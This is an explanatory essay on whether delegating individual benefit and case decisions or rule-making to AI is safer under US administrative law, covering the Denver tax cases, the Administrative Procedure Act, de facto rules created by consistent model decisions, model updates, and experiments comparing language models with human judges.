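# Delegating Case Decisions and Rule-Making to AI: Which Is Safer?

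## How does deciding a case differ from making a rule, and what can be handed to an AI?

Government agencies both decide cases and make rules. In a case decision, which lawyers call adjudication, an official applies existing rules to the situation of one person or firm. Rule-making means writing, changing or repealing general provisions that will govern many future cases. Agencies have long used software to decide cases, but computers mostly could not draft rules until the arrival of language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which read and write ordinary text. An agency can now delegate either task to AI, and the risks differ.

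Suppose a disability benefit receives 100,000 claims a year. One AI reads each claimant's medical file and work history, then grants or refuses payment. Another AI drafts the eligibility rules, which set how many months a condition must have lasted, which medical tests count as evidence, and how much part-time work a claimant may do. A mistake in one claim costs one person a payment, while a mistake in the rules affects everyone who applies. But an AI that treats all 100,000 claims alike could be applying a de facto rule, a general policy that no one enacted, so handing over case decisions may not be as safe as this difference suggests.

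### Two Denver tax cases

American lawyers usually trace the distinction to two disputes over property tax in Denver. In the first, *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and wanted the owners of the land along it to pay. It invited written objections, and the owners objected that some lots gained nothing from the paving, that the boundaries of the district were arbitrary, and that the sums were outrageous. The city council then met without telling them and fixed the tax without hearing anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the owners, holding that before the tax became final they had a right to support their objections by argument, "however brief", and if need be by proof, "however informal".

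The council had earlier ordered the paving and found, without notifying the owners, that a proper petition supported the project. The Court let that stand. The city could decide to pave without a hearing, as long as it held one before settling what each owner owed.

The second dispute was *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). Colorado's tax authorities had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by forty percent, and a company that owned land there complained that it had not been given a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*. Holmes started from the point that the order treated all owners alike, because anyone whose own valuation was out of line had already had the chance to protest. The state might have got the same result by raising the tax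 rate, and no one would say it had to hear every taxpayer before doing that. When a rule covers more than a few people, giving each a direct voice is impracticable, and they are protected instead by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". *Londoner* was different because it concerned a small number of people "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

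The same reasoning applies fairly well to the disability benefit. A claimant's ability to walk 200 meters is an individual ground, and the claimant knows more about it than the agency does. But the claimant is in the same position as everyone else on whether 200 meters is the right threshold, so a private hearing on that question would add little. Holmes's argument also depends on people having power over those who make the rules, which AI could take away. If that power is what protects people from a bad rule, then someone voters can hold accountable has to make the rule.

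### What the procedure looks like

Congress wrote the same distinction into federal law in 1946 with the *Administrative Procedure Act*. The National Archives' text of the Act defines a rule as an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future ..." that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Rule-making is the process of formulating, amending or repealing a rule. Adjudication, the Act's term for deciding cases, is the process of formulating an order, which is any final disposition in a matter other than rule-making.

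The words "or particular" are puzzling, since they allow a rule about a single firm. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, explains in its guide to the statute, *Administrative Procedure Act*, that the drafters apparently wanted to cover things like setting rates and approving corporate reorganizations. The guide also gives a more usable distinction, which is that a rule regulates future conduct while a case decision determines past and present rights and liabilities. Even so, the line is not always clear, and an agency can announce a policy while deciding a case.

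The standard procedure for making rules is notice and comment, set out in Section 553 of the Act, also in the National Archives text. The agency publishes the proposed rule, or a description of the issues, along with its legal authority. Anyone interested may send in written data, views or arguments. The agency must consider what is relevant, answer the significant objections, and issue the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least thirty days later. Anyone affected may later petition to change or repeal it.

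*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. An agency would understandably want to use a language model for this work.

Procedure for case decisions is much more uneven. In formal adjudication the agency holds something like a trial, often before an administrative law judge whose tenure and pay the Act protects, and the decision may rest only on the transcript, exhibits and filings. These requirements apply only where another statute demands a decision on the record after a hearing. The Act prescribes almost no procedure for the remaining case decisions, which according to ACUS are by far the most common form of government action. Claimants in those cases have to look to the Constitution or to the statute behind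 the particular program. They can more reliably expect an explanation than a hearing. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) point out in *Government by Algorithm* that the law generally requires officials to explain why they deny a benefit.

Courts also review case decisions and rules using different records. On judicial review, judges examine whether an official act is lawful and adequately reasoned, based on the administrative record, which is the evidence and reasons the agency had before it when it acted. For a refused claim, the record is one person's file and the reasons in the refusal letter. For a rule, it is the text, the comments and the agency's answers, and the judges' ruling can settle the matter for every claimant at once.

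Section 553 exempts matters relating to "loans, grants, benefits, or contracts", so the Act does not itself require a federal agency to consult on the rules of a benefit. ACUS notes that courts read such exemptions narrowly and that many agencies consult anyway on certain exempt rules. The disability example assumes an agency that does. If an agency doesn't consult, much of the usual protection around rule-making is missing even without AI.

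### How much to hand over

Delegation comes in degrees, from an AI that advises to one that no official may overrule. In the example scheme they would look like this:

| Degree of delegation | Deciding a claim | Making an eligibility rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The AI points an official to the medical evidence that matters | The AI sorts the public comments and lists the issues |
| Draft | The AI writes a decision with reasons, and an official rewrites it freely | The AI writes a proposed text, and officials rewrite it freely |
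| Decision with human sign-off | The AI grants or refuses, and an official approves | The AI settles the final text, and the head of the agency signs |
| Decision no official may alter | The AI's ruling binds the agency | The AI's text becomes the rule |

The official who signs formally has as much power as the official who rewrites, but how much of that power they can use depends a lot on time. If ten officials sign off all 100,000 claims, each has roughly eleven minutes per claim, working full days and doing nothing else. An agency head who signs one rule can spend weeks on it. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, is a danger in both settings, but an agency has time to check a rule far more thoroughly than a claim.

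Scholars have similarly sorted government AI by whether it suggests, offloads or supersedes a human judgment. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, object that this leaves out too much, because a system that "suggests" might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of argument. They divide the technology into five types, but three broader groups are enough for comparing deciding cases with making rules.

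Coded-rule systems, such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which determine eligibility for public benefits, follow instructions that people wrote and do not learn from data. An expert can trace what such a system did, although thousands of interacting instructions can be too complex for anyone to understand. These systems typically fail because a programmer misstated the law. Clear code can also have unfair effects. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses anyone out of work for more than six months, which could exclude women on maternity leave.

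Statistical prediction software finds which features went with which outcomes in past cases and scores new cases accordingly. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and auditors can read the weight it gives to each factor. More complex models do better on images and other messy data, but even experts cannot meaningfully inspect how these models reach a score. Any of these models can carry the inequalities of old decisions into new ones.

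Outside companies train language models for general purposes, and the agency steers them with written instructions. The agency can see little of the training data and has little control over the model. A language model's fluent explanation of an answer may not match how it produced that answer. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on language models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model with access to other software can also act as an agent, carrying out a long series of steps by itself.

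Only language models can both decide cases and write rules. Coded software and statistical scores can decide a claim, and a prediction can inform a rule, but none of these can write one. This makes track records hard to compare. Most of the long record on automated case decisions comes from older technology, while the evidence on AI-drafted rules is recent and concerns language models, so a difference in results might reflect the technology rather than the task. Researchers often generalize too far from the system they studied. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 prominent papers on AI in government and found that 41% drew conclusions broader than their evidence could support.

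### The debate since 2017, and the scale of use

The legal debate over delegating case decisions and rule-making to AI starts with Coglianese and Lehr (2017), who argued in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* that government uses of AI fit well within the existing legal framework. Coglianese (2021) developed the argument in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*. An agency could use a system to determine from medical records whether a disability claimant passes a set probability threshold. To justify the result, it could describe the type of algorithm and its objective, and show that it performs at least as well as the existing process. Similarly, officials who fine a food company for storing food too warm need not explain how a thermometer works, only that it reads accurately.

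The thermometer analogy helps a court decide whether the tool is reliable in general, but it doesn't explain the decision in a particular case. The owners in *Londoner* were asking about their own lots, and a claimant with an unusual illness will want to know why the system refused this claim. Engstrom and colleagues also noted that the duty to explain a denial is hard to reconcile with tools whose structure keeps them from being fully explainable.

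On rules, Coglianese argued that automation might make government more democratic, because a learning algorithm needs a goal stated in precise mathematical terms, which pushes lawmakers to say exactly what they want. That argument was plausible in 2021, but it doesn't apply to language models, which will draft a regulation from a vague paragraph and fill in the gaps themselves.

Engstrom and colleagues found in 2020 that 45% of the US federal agencies they studied had experimented with AI. The latest federal inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses across 56 agencies (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). About half, 1,818, were deployed or on trial (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

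Of the total, 445 uses (12.3%) are "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome with serious consequences. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information on safeguards.

The inventory behind these figures leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, and about 9% of its entries are retired systems, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, exempts many uses of off-the-shelf commercial software from individual listing unless they are high-impact.

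The "principal basis" test is also hard to apply. Agencies reviewed 110 other uses that were presumed to be high-impact and decided they were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that where an AI informs a human, it "can be really hard to tell" whether it is the principal basis. A claims system with human sign-off could be classified either way. The inventory's subject headings, such as science or law enforcement, do not separate case decisions from rule-making, so it shows that AI is widespread in government but not how much of either task agencies have delegated.

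### What "safer" means

Several tests help compare deciding cases with making rules. Spread of errors is how many people one mistake reaches, and whether mistakes are correlated, meaning they occur together because the decisions share a cause such as the same model. Reviewability is whether the people affected, and the courts, can find out what happened and challenge it. Accountability is whether an identifiable official or institution has to answer for the result.

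Caputo is right to distinguish reviewability, which means being able to understand a decision, from accountability, which means knowing who is responsible for it. A refusal letter might explain its reasons fully even if nobody is accountable for the decision, and a minister might take full responsibility for a rule that no one in the department can explain.

The remaining test is reversibility, meaning whether an agency or court can undo the mistake and how much harm remains afterwards. A court can vacate (cancel) an unlawful rule, and an agency can pay a wrongly refused claimant the money owed, but neither remedy gives back an apartment the claimant lost in the meantime.

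"Safer" can mean less harm on average or a less harmful worst case, and the two can favor different options. Suppose one way of running the disability scheme gets 1,000 claims wrong every year. Another has a 1% chance each year of getting all 100,000 wrong, and otherwise gets none wrong. Both have an expected 1,000 errors a year. An ordinary appeals office could handle 1,000 errors a year, but 100,000 in a single year would overwhelm it.

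## Does an AI that decides every case end up making the rules?

People consider case decisions safe to delegate largely because each one normally affects one person. That assumption mostly fails when one model decides every claim, though it holds up fairly well when a thousand officials decide them.

Suppose the disability benefit is for people who cannot "reliably" walk 200 meters. Some claimants can walk that far on most days but then spend the next day in bed. The rule does not settle whether they qualify, so officials have to decide, and they will decide differently. If 4,000 of the 100,000 claims are like this and officials grant 2,000 of them, whether a claimant gets paid depends on which official handles the claim. That is unfair, but the agency has no policy on bad days.

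Now one model takes over all the claims. It happens to treat "most days" as reliable, so it refuses all 4,000. This gives the agency a policy on bad days that will also apply to next year's claimants. Nobody proposed the policy, and perhaps nobody at the agency has noticed it. It is a de facto rule, with the general applicability and future effect in the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, and it lacks only the agency statement.

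The argument applies only where the rules leave gaps. If a pension starts at 65, a model that reads birth dates correctly has no policy to make. But disability rules are full of words like "reliably", which human officials interpret differently. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, compared the award rates of all the US Social Security Administration's disability judges in 2018 and found differences far too large to be chance. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, likens such systems to roulette. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, includes inconsistency among low-level officials among the problems that AI could in theory fix. So an agency would buy the model to make decisions consistent, but the model's interpretation of an unclear word would then become policy, because it would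 apply to every case.

### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

The argument is older than language models. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron wrote that automated systems combine case decisions with rule-making without following the proper procedures for either. Her main example was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which used coded rules to determine who could get food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

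Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorized. Others refused Medicaid to pregnant women and cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems. Some gave benefits to people who didn't qualify, such as food stamps to students who worked fewer than the twenty hours a week that federal law required. The system made as many as 11,000 errors a month, and hundreds of thousands in all.

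Colorado caseworkers reviewed and finalized these decisions throughout. When they spotted a problem, they often had to enter fictitious data to get the right answer, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. A newspaper reported the cancer rule in 2005, and programmers took about two years to fix it.

The system also prompted caseworkers to enter whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", although no federal or state policy called for the question. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could increase her food stamps, but the system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, a programmer may have excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives, or the "beggar" answer may have counted against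 her. If the facts were wrong, she has a right to a hearing, as the Denver landowners did in *Londoner*. If the system was applying a new rule, she should have had a chance to comment on it. She can't tell which happened, so she doesn't know which right to claim.

Colorado was a worst case, as Citron acknowledges. Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, attribute the wrong rules in such benefit systems mostly to mistakes and inattention. Many of Colorado's rules also contradicted the law, whereas the model in the disability example only fills a gap. Still, wrong rules would be harder to find in a language model. Colorado's programmers kept notes on each rule they corrected, which is how Citron could count them. Ho, Martin and colleagues describe a state agency that claims its benefits AI "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog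 in a month. If that is how the system works, nobody wrote down what it learned, and the agency would have to run test claims through it to find any wrong rules.

### When a tool counts as a rule

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, extended the argument from hand-written code to systems that learn from data. People who write ordinary rules can leave room for flexibility, as when a strict speed limit allows exceptions in an emergency. Automated assessment, in Strandburg's words, is "utterly rule-like", so the designers must decide in advance which parts of a decision the machine will make and which people will make.

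Officials may then struggle to use whatever discretion they have left. A judge can apply a blood-alcohol limit without knowing where the number came from, but needs to know the basis for a recommended sentence when considering whether to depart from it. An official who doesn't know how a tool reached its answer can't tell whether the answer already accounts for a claimant's unusual circumstances. A language model can at least give reasons in words, though they may not reflect how it actually reached its answer.

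US courts have no settled test for when a tool becomes a rule. Engstrom and Ho explain that notice and comment applies to "legislative" rules, which courts identify by asking whether a policy binds frontline staff, whether it substantially alters people's rights, and how much it adds to the statute. In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued that the model it had used to estimate hazardous waste levels at a company was just one tool among several. The court agreed that the model was "not ironclad" but still held that it was a rule requiring notice and comment. In 2007, however, the same court declined to treat EPA agreements with livestock farms as rules, even though the agreements left the agency no discretion over enforcement.

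Agencies can change policy by changing software settings. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to assess whether to detain people. The agency removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations without formal rule-making, and one study estimated that this cut releases by half.

Talbert would treat a system as a possible rule only if it meets three conditions. Officials must be required to use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests. Its design must block lawful lines of reasoning across many cases. Its output must become part of the record that courts review. An AI that decides every disability claim and writes the refusal letters clearly meets the first and third conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on how it decides cases. A model that never gives weight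 to claimants' bad days would probably meet it, even though no one designed the model to ignore them.

### May an agency make policy this way?

The agency can reasonably reply that the law allows it to make policy through cases, under *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering how to reorganize it. The SEC refused to let them profit, although it had no general rule against such purchases, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. According to Justia's summary of the case, the choice between a general rule and case-by-case decisions lies primarily in the agency's "informed discretion", and a decision is not necessarily invalid because it applies a new policy to past conduct.

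Laboratorium's *I Give Up* (2003) quotes the passage of Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in which he mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's "accumulated experience" with a problem it had never faced before.

The freedom comes with a condition the Court had set when the same dispute first reached it. *Securities and Exchange Com. vs. Chenery Corp. et al* (1943), reproduced by the SEC Historical Society, requires an agency's grounds to be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained" and requires the agency to give a "clear indication" that it has exercised the discretion Congress gave it.

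The policy on bad days fails this condition because an agency that doesn't know it has a policy has not exercised any discretion over it. The refusal letters don't help much, since each explains one refusal to one claimant and none discloses that the agency refuses everyone in the same position. The SEC, by contrast, gave its reasons in an opinion that the next company's managers could read. Talbert adds that case-by-case policy is easiest to defend when the decision-maker can respond to the facts of the case, whereas software fixes its constraints before anyone opens a file. The agency could point to the written instructions it gave the model, but those disclose a policy only on the questions they cover, and the problem lies in the questions they leave open.

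An agency could fix this fairly easily. It could run the model on invented claims that differ in one fact, find that bad days make no difference, and decide whether it agrees with that policy. If it does, it could publish a reasoned decision adopting the policy, and *Chenery* would then apply as usual. This is an advantage of using one model, because the shared habits of a thousand officials would be much harder to find, although testing only uncovers the habits that someone thinks to test for.

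### Instructions for one person at a time

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would close the gaps altogether. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule is easy to follow but will be too strict for some drivers and too lax for others. A standard adapts to the circumstances, but a driver may learn what it required only when a court decides the case. Casey and Niblett expect lawmakers to set complex goals and machines to translate them into a vast catalog of simple commands, which they call micro-directives. A driver might receive a speed limit set for the current road and weather. In the disability scheme, the standard might allow claimants to do "limited" part-time work, and the system might tell one claimant that she can work eleven hours a week.

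She would be better off under the instruction in one respect, because she would know what "limited" means before she accepts a job. Under the standard she has to guess, and she could lose her benefit if she guesses wrong.

But the distinction from the Denver cases is of little use here. The instruction concerns one person, like a case decision, but like a rule it governs future conduct and would be the same for anyone with the same facts. A hearing would examine whether eleven hours is right for her, not the system that produced the number. The public could comment on the goal, but not realistically on 100,000 separate instructions. The machine supplies most of the law's content when it translates the goal into instructions, so an agency that delegated the instructions would also delegate much of the rule-making.

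The promise of a command for every scenario also looks too optimistic. Strandburg points out that a machine-learning system is limited by its training data, and that no one can measure in advance how well it will handle cases missing from that data. A claimant with a rare illness might get an instruction as definite as everyone else's but based on much less evidence.

### When an update amends the rule

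If a model's pattern of decisions amounts to a rule, replacing the model can change that rule. For example, an update to the disability model could lower the approval rate from 60% to 52% while the enacted rules stay the same. Caputo proposes a four-factor test for "material model change", an update large enough that the agency should have to follow some procedure before adopting it.

| Factor | What it covers | What the agency might find |
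|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Whether approval rates move by more than a threshold set in advance | Approvals fall from 60,000 to 52,000 a year |
| Reasoning | Whether different considerations now drive the results | Medical tests now count for more than work history |
| Populations | Whether some groups fare differently from others | The whole fall lands on 20,000 claimants with chronic pain, whose approval rate drops from 60% to 20% |
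| Architecture | Whether the system has a new basic structure or only new training | The supplier has replaced the old model with a different kind |

With 100,000 claims a year, chance alone would rarely move the approval rate by more than half a percentage point, so a fall of eight points is real, though it could reflect a change in who applied. To rule that out, the agency can run both versions on the same 10,000 old files. Suppose the old version approves 6,000 and the new one 5,200. The net difference is 800, but the update might have turned 1,100 approvals into refusals and 300 refusals into approvals. At that rate, 14,000 claimants a year would get a different answer, not the 8,000 implied by the net difference. An update could even change who gets paid while leaving the approval rate at 60%, which is a good reason to check more than overall outcomes.

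When the model's reasoning changes, so can the evidence claimants need to send. Someone who sent a former employer's letter because work history used to count may have needed to send a specialist's report instead. Caputo suggests that an agency could detect such shifts by comparing activity inside the model on a fixed set of test cases before and after an update. An agency that rents its model may lack the access to do this.

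Caputo gives no number for the outcome threshold. This update would cross a threshold of five points but not one of ten. A supplier could also release four updates that each lower approvals by two points, eight in total, without any of them crossing a five-point threshold. The agency should therefore compare each new version with the last one it told the public about, not just with the previous version.

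A lower approval rate doesn't show that the agency has changed its policy, either. The update has corrected an error if the old model was approving people whom the enacted rules plainly exclude, but it has made new policy if the rules don't settle those cases. Someone has to read a sample of the files whose outcomes changed to find out which happened. Caputo's test would require the agency to explain the change in either case, which seems right, since claimants can't tell the difference.

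The procedure that should follow is less clear. Caputo would require the agency to update its documentation of the system, give notice and explain the expected effects, and describes this as less onerous than full notice and comment. But Caputo also argues that a material change amends the rule in fact, so the Act's existing process for amendments should apply, which for legislative rules is normally notice and comment. The second argument is meant to address *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), in which the Supreme Court barred lower courts from demanding more procedure than the Act requires when an agency changes an interpretive rule. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and an agency would want to know which one applied before installing an update.

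Caputo compares the test to the "logical outgrowth" doctrine, under which an agency must reopen comments if its final rule differs so much from the proposal that people could not have anticipated it. The comparison works if the public had a fair description of the original model, but often it won't have had one. The Social Security Administration used notice and comment when it proposed a model to pick out disability claims for quick approval. But according to Engstrom and Ho, the agency said little more than that the model would use factors like medical history to identify claims with a "high degree of probability" of disability.

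The largest change may also come before any update, when a model first replaces people. Arkansas had nurses assess how many hours of care each disabled Medicaid recipient needed, then switched to an algorithm. As Engstrom and Ho recount, a state court found in 2018 that Arkansas had broken the law by failing to notify people of the switch, and stopped the state from using the algorithm.

### Random variation and human overrides

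One objection to the whole argument is that a language model doesn't behave like a rule. These models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can produce a grant on one run and a refusal on the next. A small difference in wording can also change the result.

This weakens the argument less than it might seem to. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the 4,000 claimants with bad days and grants the rest at random. The agency then has a strict policy with 400 arbitrary exceptions. The de facto rule disappears only if results vary so much that bad days have no consistent effect on them, and an agency would be unlikely to want to defend that in court either. Sensitivity to wording can itself amount to a policy. If claimants who write fluently do better on the same medical facts, the agency is rewarding good writing without authorization from the legislature.

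The stronger objection is that officials can overrule the model. Engstrom and Ho accept that the case for notice and comment weakens as people remain more involved, provided human review is more than a formality. Reviewers need enough time and independence to reach their own view. Caputo suggests checking how often officials reject the AI's recommendation, since one who never does, or does so apparently at random, probably isn't exercising judgment.

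The overall override rate can mislead, though. Officials might reject 5% of all recommendations, mostly because of missing documents, and never overturn a refusal based on the policy on bad days. Even if they overturned 5% of those refusals, 3,800 of the 4,000 claimants would still get nothing. Each official also sees one file at a time, so they may find a single refusal defensible without realizing that the model refuses every similar claim.

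The objection succeeds when officials know how the model handles the gap, have time to think about it, and reject its answer often enough to change the overall pattern of decisions. Delegation can work this way at the advice and draft stages. But the officials will then disagree about bad days, as they did before, and the agency will lose much of the consistency it bought the model for.

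## How accurately does AI apply existing rules to cases?

Both AI and the officials it would replace make mistakes when deciding claims. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that agencies should ask whether an AI tool does a specific task better than people. Officials have been inconsistent in disability and asylum cases, so even an imperfect AI might be more consistent.

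### How much officials disagree

Americans who are refused federal disability benefits can eventually appeal to an administrative law judge. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors, estimated that the chance of winning a typical claim could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge, after adjusting for differences between claimants, judges and hearing offices. A conference paper on the same analysis, also called *Social Security Disability*, adds that the variation shrank by five points between 2007 and 2015, which officials attributed to training and quality checks.

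The unadjusted gap is wider. Chronicle Legal, a company that publishes the agency's data, reports that approval rates among 1,000 disability judges ranged from 8.6% to 98.2% in the year to July 2026, with an average of 57.6%. Some of those judges hear stronger claims than others, so GAO's older estimate is the fairer measure.

Asylum judges differ about as much, even within one court. In San Francisco, one immigration judge granted 97.1% of asylum claims over the six years to August 2025 and another granted 4.8%, according to TRAC (2025), a research group that analyzes government records. TRAC argues that the merits of the claims cannot explain large gaps between judges, which leaves factors like the judges' own preferences.

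If two judges would decide the same claim differently, one of them is wrong, unless the rules allow either decision. These figures don't show which one. A model that decided every claim the way the strictest judge in San Francisco does would be perfectly consistent but could still be wrong most of the time.

### A war crimes appeal

The best-known experiments on language models as judges avoid this problem by using invented variations on a case, so the researchers know in advance which outcome the law supports. In *Judge AI* (2026, first released in January 2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students.

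The case came from the war in the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the question was whether he could be guilty of aiding those crimes without having specifically directed his help toward them. Some participants read a precedent that supported his conviction, and others read one that supported reversing it. The researchers also varied the defendant's likability, which, unlike precedent, is not a proper reason to decide either way. In one version he was a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal.

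GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. When the precedent supported conviction, it upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs. The judges were much more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant, upholding his conviction only about 40% of the time even when the precedent supported it. The students behaved more like GPT-4o. Three of the 31 judges, who had only an hour, reached a decision that contradicted their own written reasons, which GPT-4o never did.

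GPT-4o followed precedent less faithfully than this suggests. When the precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o still upheld roughly three-quarters of convictions, a drop of only about 22 percentage points. Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward affirming lower-court decisions. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so these decisions weren't necessarily errors. The human results are also rough because there were only about eight judges for each combination.

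### A car crash under two kinds of law

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a more ordinary case than a war crimes appeal. They ran the test in 2025, using a case that Klerman and Spamann had already given to 61 federal judges. A driver crashes and badly injures his friend, whose damages for pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska doesn't. The friends live in one of these states and crash in the other, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

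Some judges had to decide as a Wyoming court would, under a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others had to decide as a South Dakota court would, under a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann wrote the materials so that the standard would point to the law of the friends' home state. They also varied which of the two friends deserved more sympathy.

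GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Posner and Saran then tested seven other models.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law | More faithful to the rule or the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | No difference |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No difference |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Rule |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Rule |
| o4-mini | 79% | No clear difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Rule |
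| 61 federal judges | 52% | Rule, though the sample is small |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | No clear difference |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Standard |

These models came out between May 2024 and November 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models an agency could buy today would perform.

GPT-4.1 and the judges scored almost the same, but they erred in very different ways. The judges' departures were scattered. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule, apparently because it treated the friends' home state as always decisive. An agency that saw only the 50% score would think the model was guessing rather than consistently applying one wrong rule.

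The 52% figure also understates the judges' accuracy. Of the 61 judges, 48 had the South Dakota version, which accounts for 26 of the 29 departures from the law. But Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, since it lets a court weigh where the injury happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centered. The Wyoming version gives a cleaner comparison. GPT-5 followed the rule in all 100 runs and 10 of 13 judges followed it, though 13 judges is a small sample.

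GPT-5's perfect score is also limited evidence of its accuracy. Running one model 200 times is more like asking one person the same question 200 times than asking 200 people. Even if each run counts as an independent test, 200 correct answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 wrong decisions a year in the disability scheme. The runs all concerned one legal problem, so they don't show how GPT-5 would do on another.

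### When following the law is a fault

Lawyers call judges formalists if they stick to the legal materials, and realists if they also weigh fairness or policy. By these definitions, the best models are formalists. This has merit, since claimants shouldn't need to be likable to get what the law gives them.

Rule-writers can't foresee every case. Suppose the disability rules accept only medical tests from the past six months, and a claimant has spent the past seven months in a coma in a hospital abroad that won't release her records. A strict formalist would refuse her, but a sensible official would look for a way around the deadline, and most people would think better of the official for it. Posner and Saran argue that judges' ability to bend rules in such cases prevents absurd results and maintains public confidence in the law.

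Posner also points out that the models decide like students. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" This argument is weaker than it sounds, because we prefer experienced judges for many reasons the experiment didn't test, such as their skill at questioning witnesses. Students might be better at following a precedent even if they would be worse judges overall.

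The judges' explanations suggest that many of their departures were mistakes. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota cases, the judge said that the friends lived in different states because the driver had moved away after the crash. The legal test is where they lived at the time of the crash, so this was a misreading that an AI should not imitate. Sympathy for the victim may still have played a part, because judges departed from the expected answer much more often when it would have capped the victim's damages (17 of 23) than when it wouldn't (9 of 25). In Wyoming, two judges openly invoked a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

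An agency that wants an AI to show some mercy may find it hard to get this by instructing the model. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's good qualities but dismissed them. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons. They suspect that models learn the "official story" of judging from published opinions, in which judges rarely admit to relying on anything except legal reasoning. None of the 31 judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, though it seems to have influenced them. Newer models might follow such instructions better.

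Strict rule-following suits a claims office better than a courtroom, because benefit officials usually have less authority than judges to depart from the rules. Posner and Saran suggest that AI could decide low-stakes disputes that depend on mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results. Claims that depend on how a word like "reliably" is interpreted wouldn't qualify.

### Facts, rules and discretion

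Deciding a disability claim requires finding the facts, reading the rule and, where the rule leaves room, exercising discretion. A single accuracy score combines these tasks, although an AI could be excellent at one and poor at another.

Both experiments mostly skipped fact-finding. The judges and models received a statement of agreed facts or another judge's findings, while a disability official starts with medical notes that may be incomplete or contradict each other. A model might interpret the 200-meter rule correctly and still wrongly refuse a claim because it relied on the wrong doctor's notes. It also has to notice when something is missing from the file, which a test that supplies all the facts can't measure.

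AI can miss important details in long files. The trial judgments in the war crimes case averaged about 164,000 words, more than GPT-4o could take in, so Posner and Saran had it write summaries and decide from those. They acknowledge that summaries can lose important nuances. A summary of a disability file, for example, could leave out the only note saying that the claimant stays in bed the day after a walk. Models such as Gemini 3 Pro could read the whole war crimes file without a summary, but a model can still overlook a detail in a file it has read in full.

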